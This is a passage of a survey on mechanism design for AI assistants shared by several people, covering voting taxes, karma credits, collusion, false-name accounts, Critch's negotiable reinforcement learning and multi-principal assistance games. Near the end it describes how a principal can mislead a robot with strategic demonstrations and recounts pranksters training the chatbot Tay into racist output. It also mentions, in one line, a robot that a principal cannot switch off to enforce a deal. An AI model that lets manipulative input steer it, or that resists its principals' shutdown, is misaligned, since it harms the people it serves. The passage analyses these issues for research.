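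To do this, User 1 needs a good idea of the others' ratings, which colleagues who meet every day could plausibly have. Theorem 1 therefore holds only for a single decision in which a point is worth exactly one unit of convenience and nobody's balance is too low.

### A quota on strong claims

A designer who plans for a whole series of decisions can also use a budget to get people to be honest. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) show how to do this without payments in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, published in *Econometrica* in 2007.

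In the first example, two people choose between two options. Each gains 1 or 2 from getting the option they prefer, and every combination of preferences and values is equally likely. If they vote and toss a coin when they disagree, their combined gain averages 2.25. This falls short of the best possible average, 2.375, because the coin sometimes favours the person who cares less. Asking them how much they care doesn't help with a single decision, since both would always say 2.

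Now suppose they face a large number *K* of such decisions. The mechanism requires each person to report each of the four possible preferences exactly *K*/4 times, and it decides every case as if the reports were true. Someone who reports a 2 where they feel a 1 must report a 1 somewhere else where they feel a 2. They would improve their chances on a decision that matters less to them by reducing their chances on one that matters more.

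The theorem covers any rule for collective decisions that is Pareto optimal on average, before people know their preferences. As the number of decisions grows, the share of false reports approaches zero in some equilibria, and the average result in every equilibrium approaches what the rule would achieve with full honesty. A person who is as honest as the quota allows can secure nearly their intended average gain, whatever the others do. Even groups that lie together gain almost nothing, a protection the Clarke tax doesn't offer. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected the bound on the number of lies, but the share of lies still approaches zero.

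These guarantees hold only if the designer knows how often each person has each preference, and if preferences are independent between people and from one decision to the next. If Carla has a deadline every Monday for two months, she will use up her strong claims early, even though all of them are true.

### Credits and karma

Other researchers give users a budget of credits to spend when they choose. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) defines such credits as a currency with no value outside the mechanism. Convenience points fit this definition, although users can save them and the paper's credits expire. The paper's mechanism guarantees a constant-factor approximation for consumer surplus at every equilibrium.

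*Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies* (2025) describes how the goals of this research have changed. Early work tried to reproduce the results of mechanisms that use money, and Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer eventually did so with a vanishing loss of efficiency. But their method requires the designer to know how people's preferences are distributed, and it guarantees nothing if some users don't play the equilibrium. The same researchers then showed that in a repeated auction where the highest bidder pays their bid in credits, each user can secure half of the most they could get from their fair share of the goods, whatever the others do. However, it isn't an equilibrium for everybody to follow the strategy that secures this half.

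These auctions give an item to one user at a time, whereas everyone in a meeting shares the chosen time. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies shared goods, such as telescope data that several research groups can use. Every round uses a mechanism that is truthful when users pay with money, but charges them credits instead. Users report their true value divided by a constant, which each user chooses so that their credits last until the end. This is the same adjustment as dividing by λ in the 1994 scheduler, and it shows that a mechanism that is truthful with money doesn't produce literally truthful reports when it charges credits.

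Onyeze and colleagues prove that there is an approximate equilibrium of this kind whose outcome is close to the core. In the core, no subgroup could use its combined share of the resource to make all its members better off. The error is at most 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n for *n* users, plus a term that vanishes over time. Without that term, the bound is 0.83 for three users and 1.93 for ten, and an error of zero would put the outcome in the core. Because there is no money, the users' values have no common unit, so they don't use the sum of those values as a measure. Their mechanism can discourage free-riding by denying some users access to a good, but a scheduler can't give participants different times for the same meeting.

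In a karma economy, users also bid with credits they can't trade, but the system returns the credits it collects to the users. Elokda, Censi and colleagues (2025) give the example of motorway priority lanes in *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies*. Drivers who win a place lose karma, and the others gain some to use another day, so users "play against their future selves".

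A simplified version with two days shows why drivers might save their tokens. Each driver has one token, the lanes have room for half of the drivers, and on any day a driver's urgency is low (L) or high (H) with equal probability. For a driver with low urgency on the first day, waiting is least attractive if nobody else uses a token that day, because the driver could then be certain of getting in and gaining L. If the driver waits, everybody competes on the second day, when the chance of a place is one half and the average urgency is (L + H)/2, so the expected gain is (L + H)/4. Even then, waiting is better if H is more than three times L. On the second day, tokens have no further use, so drivers spend them regardless of urgency, a problem that karma economies avoid by having no last day.

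Elokda and colleagues show that under certain conditions, an equilibrium of a karma economy maximises the product of the users' long-run gains, which is the criterion Nash proposed for bargaining. Maximising the sum instead would favour users who report large numbers. In a simulation of the priority lanes, drivers with a constant moderate urgency never got into the lanes when the system maximised the sum. In the 1994 scheduler, too, a colleague with mild preferences could lose every vote, accumulating points but never getting a time they like.

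An equilibrium doesn't always exist, since a minority that wants only a resource that takes little karma can keep gaining karma forever. The mechanism is also still rarely used in practice, according to *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024). *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) identifies only one real system that resembles karma, which distributes donated food among food banks in the United States.

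The theory also assumes so many users that no individual can affect the price. If Ana, Ben and Carla shared a karma economy, each would get back a third of their own payments, and the price would jump whenever one of them had a deadline.

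## What later theory showed about the guarantees, 1999 to 2010

Ephrati and Rosenschein used the Clarke tax to get both honest reports and the outcome with the largest total worth. Economists had found several limits of such taxes in the 1970s, and computer scientists took up these results around 1999, when a preliminary version of Nisan and Ronen's *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* appeared. Nisan and Ronen considered computers on the internet that belong to different owners and can't be relied on to follow instructions. They cite Ephrati and Rosenschein's 1991 voting paper as related work, but they also ask what happens when the goal isn't the largest total worth, or when nobody can compute the outcome that achieves it.

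### Only weighted sums

A designer who prefers the product or the minimum of the worths might look for a different tax that makes people honest under that rule. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that such a tax usually doesn't exist. His theorem covers rules that choose one alternative without using chance, where at least three alternatives can win and a person's worth for each alternative can be any number. If payments can make honesty a dominant strategy under such a rule, the rule must choose the alternative *k* with the largest value of

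c(k) + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(k).

Here wᵢ is a fixed weight for person *i*, and c(k) is a fixed bonus or handicap for alternative *k*. The Clarke vote has equal weights and no bonuses, while a dictatorship puts all the weight on one person.

The meeting example shows why the minimum fails. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* proves that in a truthful mechanism, once the others have reported, Carla's payment can depend only on which day wins. If two reports led to the same day at different prices, she would always send the cheaper one, even when it was false.

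Carla's worths for Monday to Thursday were 1, 3, 4 and 2, and the minimum picked Wednesday. She will report these worths honestly only if Wednesday costs at most 3 points more than Monday. Suppose her worths were instead 11, 14, 15 and 12. The lowest worth for Monday is then Ben's 9, so Monday wins. But she now prefers Wednesday to Monday by 4 points, so she will report honestly only if Wednesday costs at least 4 points more. No prices satisfy both conditions. The product fails in the same way. It picks Tuesday in the first case and Monday in the second, although Carla's preference for Tuesday over Monday has grown from 2 points to 3.

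The designer can still favour Carla by giving her a larger weight, as long as the weight doesn't depend on what anybody reports. If the assistant raised her weight every time she lost a vote, she would have a reason to lose unimportant ones.

Limiting the worths to a fixed scale allows some truthful rules that don't maximise a weighted sum. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, repeat a known counterexample to Roberts' theorem with two people, three alternatives and worths between 0 and 1. The rule normally maximises the sum, with a handicap of 1.5 for alternative *a*. But it always picks *c* if the first person prefers *c* to *b* by at least 0.5 and the second prefers *b* to *c* by at least 0.5. Suitable payments make this rule truthful, although it doesn't maximise any weighted sum. However, Mishra and Sen prove that a truthful rule that treats all alternatives alike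 must maximise a weighted sum even on such a scale, if every worth between the two ends is possible. The product and the minimum treat all days alike but don't maximise a weighted sum, so no payments can make them truthful on such a scale.

Dropping the assumption that people value money linearly doesn't remove the limit either. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends the theorem to a class of more general preferences, provided that nobody loses by taking part and the mechanism never pays anyone. The paper concludes that the rule must then maximise a weighted sum of what people are willing to pay. Pivato's objection that the tax favours the rich therefore still applies, unless the weights correct for it.

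However, suppose each person has only one private number. For example, the assistant might see from the calendars which days suit each person, and only have to ask how much getting one of those days matters to them. Honesty is then possible under any rule in which reporting a higher number never turns a winner into a loser. Winners pay the lowest number they could have reported and still won. Nisan gives maximising the minimum as an example of such a rule. In the original meeting problem, each person has four private numbers.

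Nisan and Ronen studied a goal closely related to the minimum, which is to divide tasks among workers so that the last one finishes as early as possible. Their truthful mechanism gives each task to the fastest worker and pays that worker an amount equal to the second-fastest time. If three tasks take Ana 60 minutes each and take Ben and Carla 61 minutes each, Ana gets all three and finishes after 180 minutes, although the group could have finished in 61 by taking one task each. With *n* workers, the result can take up to *n* times as long as necessary. Nisan and Ronen proved that no truthful mechanism can guarantee a factor below 2 without using chance. They conjectured that *n* is the best possible factor, which Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved in 2023.

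The problem disappears if the mechanism can observe how long the work really takes and pay afterwards. In Nisan and Ronen's solution, the mechanism pays each worker for the time they spent, plus a "bonus" equal to minus the finishing time of the whole project, calculated from that worker's actual speed and the others' declared speeds. The payment for time cancels out the worker's own effort, so the worker's only remaining interest is in the project finishing early. An assistant that assigns chores could use this method if it can see when people finish. It can't observe how much Carla liked meeting on Wednesday, so for choices like the meeting it remains limited to weighted sums if honesty is to be a dominant strategy.

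### When the winner is only approximately the best

The proof that honesty is optimal under the Clarke tax assumes that the group finds the alternative with the largest total reported value. When there are too many alternatives to compare, a designer might charge the usual tax but use a faster algorithm that finds a good alternative, not necessarily the best. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen 2011, first appeared in 2000) shows that honesty is then generally no longer optimal.

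They illustrate the problem with a Vickrey auction for a single item, worth $2 million to Alice, $1.7 million to Bob and $1 million to Carol. Suppose the algorithm mistakenly picks the second-highest bidder and charges the third-highest bid. If everyone is honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would do better to bid $1.6 million, because she would then win and gain $1 million. But Bob could respond by bidding less than Alice, and so on. Nobody has a dominant strategy, and even Carol may end up with the item.

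Alice's first lie gives the item to the person who values it most. The proof for the Clarke tax showed that a person's net benefit rises with the total worth of the outcome, calculated from their own true worths and the others' reports. If the algorithm misses the largest total, they may therefore gain by lying to push it towards a larger one. The same thing happened in the step-by-step planner of 1993, where an agent's lie kept the search going until it reached a state that satisfied everyone.

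Nisan and Ronen prove that this affects nearly all practical algorithms for auctions in which people bid on combinations of items. If such an auction is truthful and uses VCG payments but doesn't always find the best allocation, it sometimes withholds an item from the only person who wants it. For a broad class of cost-minimisation problems, a truthful mechanism that uses VCG payments is either optimal or can be arbitrarily far from optimal.

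One remedy is to shorten the list of alternatives before the agents report their preferences, then find the exact best option on that list. For example, an assistant could draw up 50 schedules in advance and choose the one with the largest total reported value, instead of comparing all 30,240 ways to fit five meetings into ten slots. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, although the best possible schedule may not be on the list. This argument doesn't cover the 1991 generator, which built its list from the agents' declarations.

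Nisan and Ronen also propose a "second chance" mechanism that works with any algorithm. Each person reports their worths and submits an appeal, a small program that takes everyone's reports and returns a different input for the algorithm. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original reports and on every suggested input. It then chooses the outcome with the largest total worth according to the original reports, and charges VCG payments.

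Suppose a bidder values two items at $3 million together and $1 million each separately. The bidder has noticed that the algorithm often finds better allocations when the bidder reports that each item alone is worth nothing. The bidder can report the true values instead of lying, and submit an appeal that has the mechanism try the false ones as well. The mechanism ignores the false values if they lead to a worse result.

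This makes honesty what Nisan and Ronen call "feasibly dominant", meaning that the agent knows of no situation in which it would do better by acting differently. They prove that a feasibly dominant honest action exists if the agent has studied only the algorithm, not the others' possible appeals, and has enough computing time for its own appeal. An appeal to an assistant could be as simple as asking it to check a particular schedule.

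Rounding the reports can also leave an agent without a dominant strategy. Kress and Boutilier (2004), in *A Study of Limited-Precision, Incremental Elicitation in Auctions*, consider a second-price auction that allows only a few bid amounts. Suppose Ana values an item at 5 but can bid only 4 or 6, ties go to a random bidder, and she has one rival. If the rival bids 4, Ana should bid 6, because she then wins for certain and pays 4. If the rival bids 6, she should bid 4, because a tie at 6 might force her to pay 6. Kress and Boutilier restore the dominant strategy by letting the bidder drawn in a tie refuse the item. Ana can then safely bid 6, but sometimes nobody gets the item. A similar right of refusal in scheduling would sometimes leave a group without a meeting.

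None of this matters much for a choice between four days, since the assistant can add up four totals. But if it plans a whole week by trial and error, or picks an option by judgement without calculating the totals, users who learn its habits have a reason to adjust their reports accordingly.

### Why the tax can't all be returned

In the 1991 scheme, the tax had to leave the group. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that a designer has little room to change this. If honesty is a dominant strategy and the group always makes the best decision, the payments must have the form Theodore Groves had proposed, in which each person pays an amount that depends only on the others' reports, minus the others' total worth for the chosen alternative. Holmstrom (1979) showed that this is still true when only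 some worths are possible, provided the possible worths form a convex set, one without gaps or dents.

Green and Laffont also proved that if people may place any value on each option, no payments of this form add up to zero in every case. *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* restates this result. An example with two people shows why. Ana and Ben are deciding whether to hold an extra meeting. Having no meeting is worth 0 to both, and we need to consider only cases where each of them values the meeting at 2 or −1. The meeting should take place unless both value it at −1.

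Ana's payment is a number that depends only on Ben's report, minus what the decision is worth to Ben. Ben's payment works the same way. For the payments to cancel out, the two numbers must add up to the decision's total worth, which is 4 if both report 2, 0 if both report −1, and 1 if they disagree. Adding the two cases of agreement shows that the four possible numbers, two for each person, must total 4. Adding the two cases of disagreement shows that the same four numbers must total 2, so the payments can't cancel out in every case.

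A designer can avoid the waste by accepting a weaker form of honesty. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet did this in 1979 with a mechanism that *Coalition-Proof Full Efficient Implementation* (Safronov, 2018) compares with VCG. Each person receives a payment equal to the average benefit their report brings the others, who split the payment equally. Suppose the worths 2 and −1 are equally likely. If Ana reports 2, the meeting is certain to happen, which is worth 0.5 to Ben on average. If she reports −1, it happens only if he wants it, which is worth 1 to him on average. Ben therefore pays her 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, and she pays him by the same rule.

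If Ana and Ben disagree, the one who wants the meeting pays the reluctant one 0.5 overall, and no money is lost. Someone who knows only the probabilities does best by reporting honestly. But if Ana finds out that Ben will report 2, she can gain 0.5 by pretending to be reluctant, because the meeting will take place anyway.

In 2006 Ruggiero Cavallo found a way to return part of the tax without weakening the guarantee. Each of the *n* participants gets back 1/*n* of the lowest total tax that could have resulted if they had changed their own report and the others' had stayed the same. Participants can't influence their own refunds, and the refunds never add up to more than the tax. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share a parking space that is worth 12, 9 and 6 to them. Ana gets it and pays 9, of which 2 goes back to her, 2 to Ben and 3 to Carla.

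| Person | Others' worths | Smallest possible tax | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Ben | 12, 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Carla | 12, 9 | 9 | 3 |

The group recovers 7 of the 9 points. Cavallo's rule works here because everybody knows the space is worth nothing to those who don't get it.

In a vote on a shared outcome, the refund is usually zero. In the five-voter example, any voter could have eliminated the tax by declaring a very large worth for the state the others already preferred. That voter would not have changed the result, and with such a large lead, neither would anyone else. The smallest possible tax is therefore zero for every voter, and the same is true of the meeting.

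So an assistant that charges money for shared decisions can't avoid the waste if it requires honesty to be a dominant strategy. If it charges points, it can delete them without destroying anything of value and issue new ones on a fixed schedule, as the 1994 scheduler did. *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* concerns groups without outside funding, and newly issued points are in effect outside funding.

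### Voters who act together

The five-voter example shows how easily agents can manipulate the Clarke tax together, a problem that Ephrati and Rosenschein had left open. State 3 won with 209 points, and voters 2 and 4 paid taxes of 12 and 9. Suppose these two voters agree to add 12 points each to their reports for state 3. Without voter 2, state 3 would now tie with state 1 at 161, and without voter 4 it would beat state 2 by 152 to 149. Neither voter is pivotal any longer, so both taxes fall to zero. Each exaggeration saves the other voter money and costs the voter who makes it nothing, so neither has a reason to break the agreement.

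This agreement doesn't change the outcome, but others can. Voters 1 and 5 prefer state 1, which would give them 21 and 36 points more than state 3. Alone, voter 1 would have to pay 69 to get it and voter 5 would have to pay 84. If both add 100 points to their reports for state 1, it wins with 361. It would still win if either had not voted, so they pay nothing. The true total worth of the outcome falls from 209 to 161. Any two voters who want the same thing can get it without paying by claiming a large enough worth for it.

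Green and Laffont (1979) proved in *Coalition Incentive Compatibility* that the designer can't prevent manipulation by coalitions, even partly, by adjusting the part of each agent's payment that depends only on the other agents' reports.

Safronov proposes a different mechanism, in which people compensate each other in pairs. His example is a city that can build one park, either near residents 1 and 3 or near resident 2. A nearby park is worth either 8 or 20 to each resident, with equal probability. Suppose it is worth 8 each to residents 1 and 3 and 20 to resident 2, so resident 2 should get it. Under VCG, residents 1 and 3 can both claim 20 and get the park without paying.

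In Safronov's mechanism, the city processes the reports in a fixed order and recalculates everyone's expected benefit after each one. Everybody else pays the reporter for any increase in their own expected benefit, or receives compensation from the reporter for any decrease. At the start, resident 2's expected benefit from the decision is 2.5. If resident 1 honestly reports 8, this rises to 5, so resident 2 pays 2.5. Resident 2's own report then lowers the combined expected benefit of residents 1 and 3 from 18 to 14, so resident 2 pays them 4. When resident 3 honestly reports 8, resident 2's expected benefit rises from 10 to 20, so resident 2 pays another 10.

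If residents 1 and 3 are honest, they get 16.5 in total without the park. If both claim 20, they get the park, which is worth 16 to them, but they must pay resident 2 compensation of 2.5, so they end up with 13.5. The payments also balance. However, the city must know how likely each resident is to value the park at each amount, and the residents' valuations must be independent of each other. Honesty is also no longer a dominant strategy for everyone.

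Collusion is a serious problem for a shared assistant. Its users are often colleagues or relatives who can talk to each other without it, and two of them can exaggerate the same preference with little planning. The assistant rarely has reliable probabilities for what they want, so it would struggle to use Safronov's remedy.

### One person under several names

A person who can vote under several names can manipulate the outcome without an accomplice. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara studied this problem in internet auctions, where they called such bids false-name bids. In the five-voter example, voter 1 could add 100 points to the original report for state 1, then register a second account and use it to report 100 for state 1 and nothing for the other states. State 1 would win and neither account would be pivotal, so voter 1 would gain 21 points and pay nothing. Yokoo and his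 colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of items can both make false names unprofitable and always allocate the items efficiently.

In 2006, Lawrence Ausubel and Paul Milgrom tried to explain why so few real auctions use VCG, in a wide critique that included bidding under false names. In one of their examples, a large bidder would pay $2 billion for two licences together but nothing for one alone. Two small bidders would each pay $2 billion for a single licence. The small bidders win but pay nothing, because each licence is worthless to the large bidder without the other. If only one small bidder had taken part, the seller would have received $2 billion, so adding a bidder can reduce the seller's revenue to zero.

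If a licence were worth only $0.5 billion to each of the small bidders, they would lose by bidding honestly, but they could still win and pay nothing if both bid $2 billion. A single bidder could do the same by bidding under two names. Ausubel and Milgrom also point out that bidders may not want to reveal their true values, and that honesty stops being a dominant strategy when bidders have limited budgets. User 3 in the 1994 scheduler had the same budget problem after running low on points.

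An assistant that runs a vote isn't trying to raise revenue, so the low prices matter only if somebody depends on the tax for compensation. False names matter more. A company can largely prevent them by tying every vote to an employee, but on an open service, where one person may be able to create many accounts or send many AI agents, the assistant would need a reliable way to tell how many people it is serving.

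### Decisions that affect later ones

The remaining limit concerns decisions that follow one another. A tax that covers only today's loss ignores what today's decision costs people later. Parkes notes in a survey that researchers have designed mechanisms for sequences of decisions, including ones where the participants change over time. The best-known is the dynamic pivot mechanism, which Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki published in 2010. In each period, people report what they currently know about their own worths. The mechanism chooses the action that is best for the group over time and charges each person

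the most the others could expect from now on without this person
− what the others get now
− the most the others could expect from the next period on without this person, given today's action.

Suppose Ana and Ben have one hour of a consultant's time, which only one of them can use, either today or tomorrow. The hour is worth 10 to Ana today and nothing tomorrow. Ben can't use it today, but tomorrow it will be worth either 4 or 12 to him, with equal probability. A Clarke tax on today's decision alone would charge Ana nothing, so she would take the hour even if it were worth only 1 to her. The dynamic pivot mechanism charges her 8, Ben's expected value from using it tomorrow. She therefore takes the hour only if it is worth more than 8 to her, which is also the best decision for the two of them together.

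The same charge would have deterred one of the lies in the step-by-step planner. That lie left the other agent 9 points worse off, because the group never discovered the better state, but the liar paid a stepwise tax of only 2 points. The dynamic pivot mechanism would charge 9. To set that charge, however, it has to know where both options lead, which the planner's search was supposed to find out.

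The guarantee is weaker than dominance. In each period, honesty is a person's best policy whatever the others currently know, but only if the others are honest and only on average over what is still uncertain. Economists call this periodic ex post incentive compatibility. *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* explains that, for a single decision, an ex post equilibrium is as strong as a dominant one if people can act only in ways that some honest participant would. In a series of decisions, Ben can break this condition by basing tomorrow's report on Ana's report today, as voter 5 did when threatening voter 4.

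The need for forecasts is probably a bigger obstacle for a shared assistant. Bergemann and Välimäki assume that everyone knows how worths can change from one period to the next, but an assistant would have to estimate this for each user. They also assume payments in money, which has the same value in every period, unlike the convenience points of the 1994 scheduler.

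## One machine learning the goals of several people, 2017 to 2020

In the mechanisms described so far, participants report how much the outcomes are worth to them, and most of the guarantees depend on payments. From 2017, researchers associated with Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley, studied a different version of the problem, in which one machine belongs to all of its principals, has to work out what they want, and usually can't charge them.

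The papers from this period started from the assistance game, a model of a robot with a single human principal. The two act in turn, and both work towards what the human wants, which the robot doesn't know at first and has to infer from the human's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still defines the game this way, with one human. Adding more people raises the questions of what the robot should maximise and how it can learn this from people who may gain by misleading it.

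### Harsanyi's theorem

By Roberts's theorem, weighted sums are the only rules that payments can make truthful. John Harsanyi had already derived weighted sums in 1955, from assumptions that don't involve honesty. He assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, ranks risky prospects by their expected worth. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, this requires independence: if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both doesn't change which is better. He also assumed that if everybody finds one prospect at least as good as another, the group does too. It follows that an outcome's worth to the group is a weighted sum of its worth to each person.

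The minimum rule, which ranks options by their worth to the worst-off person, can override a preference everyone shares or violate independence, depending on how it handles chance. Suppose option X is worth 10 to Ana and nothing to Ben, option Y is the reverse, and option Z is worth 4 to each. Tossing a coin between X and Y gives each of them 5 on average, so both prefer the coin toss to Z. But X and Y each leave one person with 0, so a group that ranks outcomes by the minimum prefers Z. If the group instead takes the minimum of the expected worths, it scores the coin toss at 5 and X and Y at 0. This violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally bad options to be no better than either.

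The theorem doesn't specify the weights. It also assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. Andrew Critch, who worked with Russell on this problem, pointed out in an interview with Filan (2020) that the theorem doesn't state this assumption explicitly.

### When the principals disagree about the facts

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, dropped the assumption. His example is a robot that divides a cake between two people. Suppose a whole cake is worth 30 to Ana, half a cake 20 and none 0, and the same is true of Ben. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Ana is 90% sure that it will be red, while Ben thinks there is only a 30% chance of red and otherwise expects green. (In Critch's version, Ben's figure is 10%.)

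Ana and Ben start with equal weights. When the robot sees the cake, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to what it saw. If the cake is red, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.3, or 3 to 1. The table shows the weighted sum for each way to divide the cake, with the weights scaled to add up to 1.

| Colour | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | All to Ana | Half each | All to Ben |
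|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.75 | 0.25 | **22.5** | 20 | 7.5 |
| Green | 0.125 | 0.875 | 3.75 | 20 | **26.25** |

The robot therefore gives the whole cake to Ana if it is red and to Ben if it is green. Before seeing the cake, Ana expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this rule and Ben expects 0.7 × 30 = 21, so both prefer it to an equal split, which is worth 20 to each.

No robot with fixed weights can do as well for both. Such a robot splits the cake if each weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. If Ana's weight is exactly 2/3, giving her everything and splitting the cake are equally good by the robot's weights. It could then let the colour decide, but Ben would never get more than half.

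Critch's theorem extends this to any number of steps. After the robot has made observations *o*, a Pareto optimal policy picks the action *a* with the largest value of

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a].

Here wᵢ is person *i*'s starting weight, and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that person gave to the observations, given what the robot did. The last factor is the value that person would expect from the action. The robot uses each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for them, and shifts weight towards whoever better predicted the observations. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay constant and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's.

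The proof uses an imaginary coin that lands on Ana's side with probability w₁. If it does, the world works as Ana believes and only her worths count. Otherwise, the world works as Ben believes and only his worths count. Critch shows that a policy is Pareto optimal for the two of them exactly when it is the best policy for this imaginary problem, for some choice of weights. The robot can't see the coin, so it uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of how the coin landed, and that estimate gives the new weights.

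The rule works like a bet for influence over the robot. In the cake example, both people expect to win. Ana expects her weight to be 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.69 after the robot sees the cake, and Ben, using his own probabilities, expects the same for his weight.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) suggests that such agreements could make shared systems more attractive, from office assistants that a team controls together to AI systems shared by two nations that might otherwise race to build competing ones. But Pareto optimality alone doesn't settle the terms of the agreement. A robot that ignores Ben completely can also be Pareto optimal, so the principals still have to bargain over the starting weights.

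### Whether the loser would keep to the agreement

Critch and Russell add the condition that the principals must still be willing to uphold the contract once its implicit bets have been settled. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) examines how the agreement looks to the losing side. In its simulation, a robot moves across a grid with two goals, one for each principal. Principal 1 believes every move succeeds, while principal 2 believes a move fails 20% of the time.

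In a world where moves always succeed, the robot first heads for principal 2's goal. Each success counts slightly in favour of principal 1, and eight in a row multiply that principal's relative weight by 1/0.8⁸, or about 6. The robot then turns towards principal 1's goal. Principal 2 expects a good result until the robot turns, after which its expected reward falls sharply. In a world where moves can fail, the first move happens to fail. Principal 1 had considered failure impossible, so its weight drops to zero and stays there. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a principal in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

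Ben would have good reason to complain about the cake too. Whatever the cake's colour, the bet produces a total worth of 30, while an equal split would have produced 40. Both expected to gain only because they disagreed, and at least one of them was wrong. Once the cake turns out to be red, Ben would like to go back to an equal split, but Ana would lose 10 by agreeing. The deal therefore needs someone to enforce it, or a robot that Ben can't switch off. After ten observations like the first, the weights would be 59,049 (3¹⁰) to 1, and Ben would have almost nothing to lose by leaving.

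Critch doesn't recommend the rule. He told Filan that it describes what Pareto optimality requires, and that the resulting dynamics can lead to many bad outcomes. He values Pareto optimality because it makes both sides more likely to prefer a joint plan to their alternatives, but someone who pursues only Pareto optimality may end up exploiting people's differences in belief. The rule also favours the better informed, because a person who misjudges how the world works loses influence over what the robot should try to achieve.

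One NIPS referee for *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) doubted that human principals would accept such a policy, since people often choose a fairer outcome over a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else. The referee also doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough. Another referee thought the rule would eliminate cheating, because principals benefit from supplying a model that predicts well.

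The cake example contradicts this last point. Suppose Ana knows Ben's figures and claims to be only 62% sure that the cake will be red. If it is red, the weights are in the ratio 0.62 to 0.30, and she still gets the whole cake. If it is green, the ratio is 0.38 to 0.70, and the robot splits the cake instead of giving it all to Ben. Ana's expected worth rises from 27 to 29, while Ben's falls from 21 to 14. Critch lists honest reporting of both beliefs and worths as an open problem, and notes that principals might also exaggerate how well they could do without an agreement.

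Critch's theorem avoids the issue by assuming that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ana thinks Ben knows something about cakes that she doesn't, she would do better to learn from him first. Critch suggests that she might trade some of her weight for his information, but he leaves the procedure for future work.

People who discount the future differently cause a similar shift. Suppose a benefit loses 10% of its worth to Ana for every week she has to wait, and 50% to Ben. If a robot maximises the sum of their benefits, as each valued them at the start, then after three weeks it gives Ana's benefits (0.9/0.5)³ = 5.8 times as much weight as Ben's. It therefore has to track how long ago they made the agreement. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which cites the work of Desai and colleagues,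 makes the general point in its title. A non-Markovian reward depends on the history as well as the current state.

### Demonstrations as ballots

In two papers from July and December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues considered a robot that has to learn what its principals want, which Critch's robot already knows. In their multi-principal assistance game, a robot acts for *N* people, each with a private reward function that assigns a number to every action in every state. The robot tries to maximise a measure of social welfare, usually the sum of the true rewards, while each person tries to maximise their own reward.

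Both papers focus on games in which the people act first. Each person gives a demonstration, which is a sequence of states and actions, and the robot then chooses its own sequence. The July paper describes this as voting by demonstration, and cites Ephrati and Rosenschein's 1996 article as an example of voting theory in the design of multi-agent systems.

If the demonstrations affect only the robot's decision, they work like ballots. There are finitely many possible demonstrations, and the robot's learning method turns one from each person into a decision, possibly with some randomness. Gibbard's 1978 theorem therefore covers every such method. Again, the only ones that give everyone a dominant strategy are lotteries over two-option rules and rules in which one person decides. The theorem applies whether or not the dominant strategy is an honest demonstration, so interpreting the demonstrations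 more cleverly doesn't avoid the result.

People can also easily find a lie that benefits them when the robot uses at least one common type of learning method. The robot measures certain features of the demonstrations, such as how much time people spend on each task, and adopts a policy that reproduces the average. Suppose Ana and Ben show a robot how to spend its ten-hour day. Ana cleans for 4 hours and cooks for 6. Ben wants the robot to clean for 6 hours. If he demonstrates this honestly, the robot cleans for 5 hours. If he instead cleans for 8 hours (2 × 6 − 4), the robot cleans for the 6 hours he wants.

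In general, a strategic demonstrator multiplies the feature counts of their ideal policy by *N* and subtracts everyone else's counts. If no possible demonstration has the resulting counts, they look for the one whose counts are closest. Fickinger and colleagues write this as a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, so the time needed doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The July paper calls the solution approximate because it uses the distance between feature counts as a stand-in for the person's reward. The demonstrator also has to know or guess what the others will show.

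In a test on a 5-by-6 grid, whether one simulated person gained by misleading the robot depended on what the other person valued. The first person valued two of three features, at 0.9 and 1. An honest demonstration worked best when the other person valued only the feature that the first person valued at 0.9, but a misleading one worked better when the other person valued only the third feature.

The December paper gives Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a real example. Tay learned from messages on Twitter, and in 2016 pranksters trained it to make racist comments in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues blame both how extreme the messages were and how many there were. They believe this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where writing such messages has consequences.

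### Demonstrations with consequences

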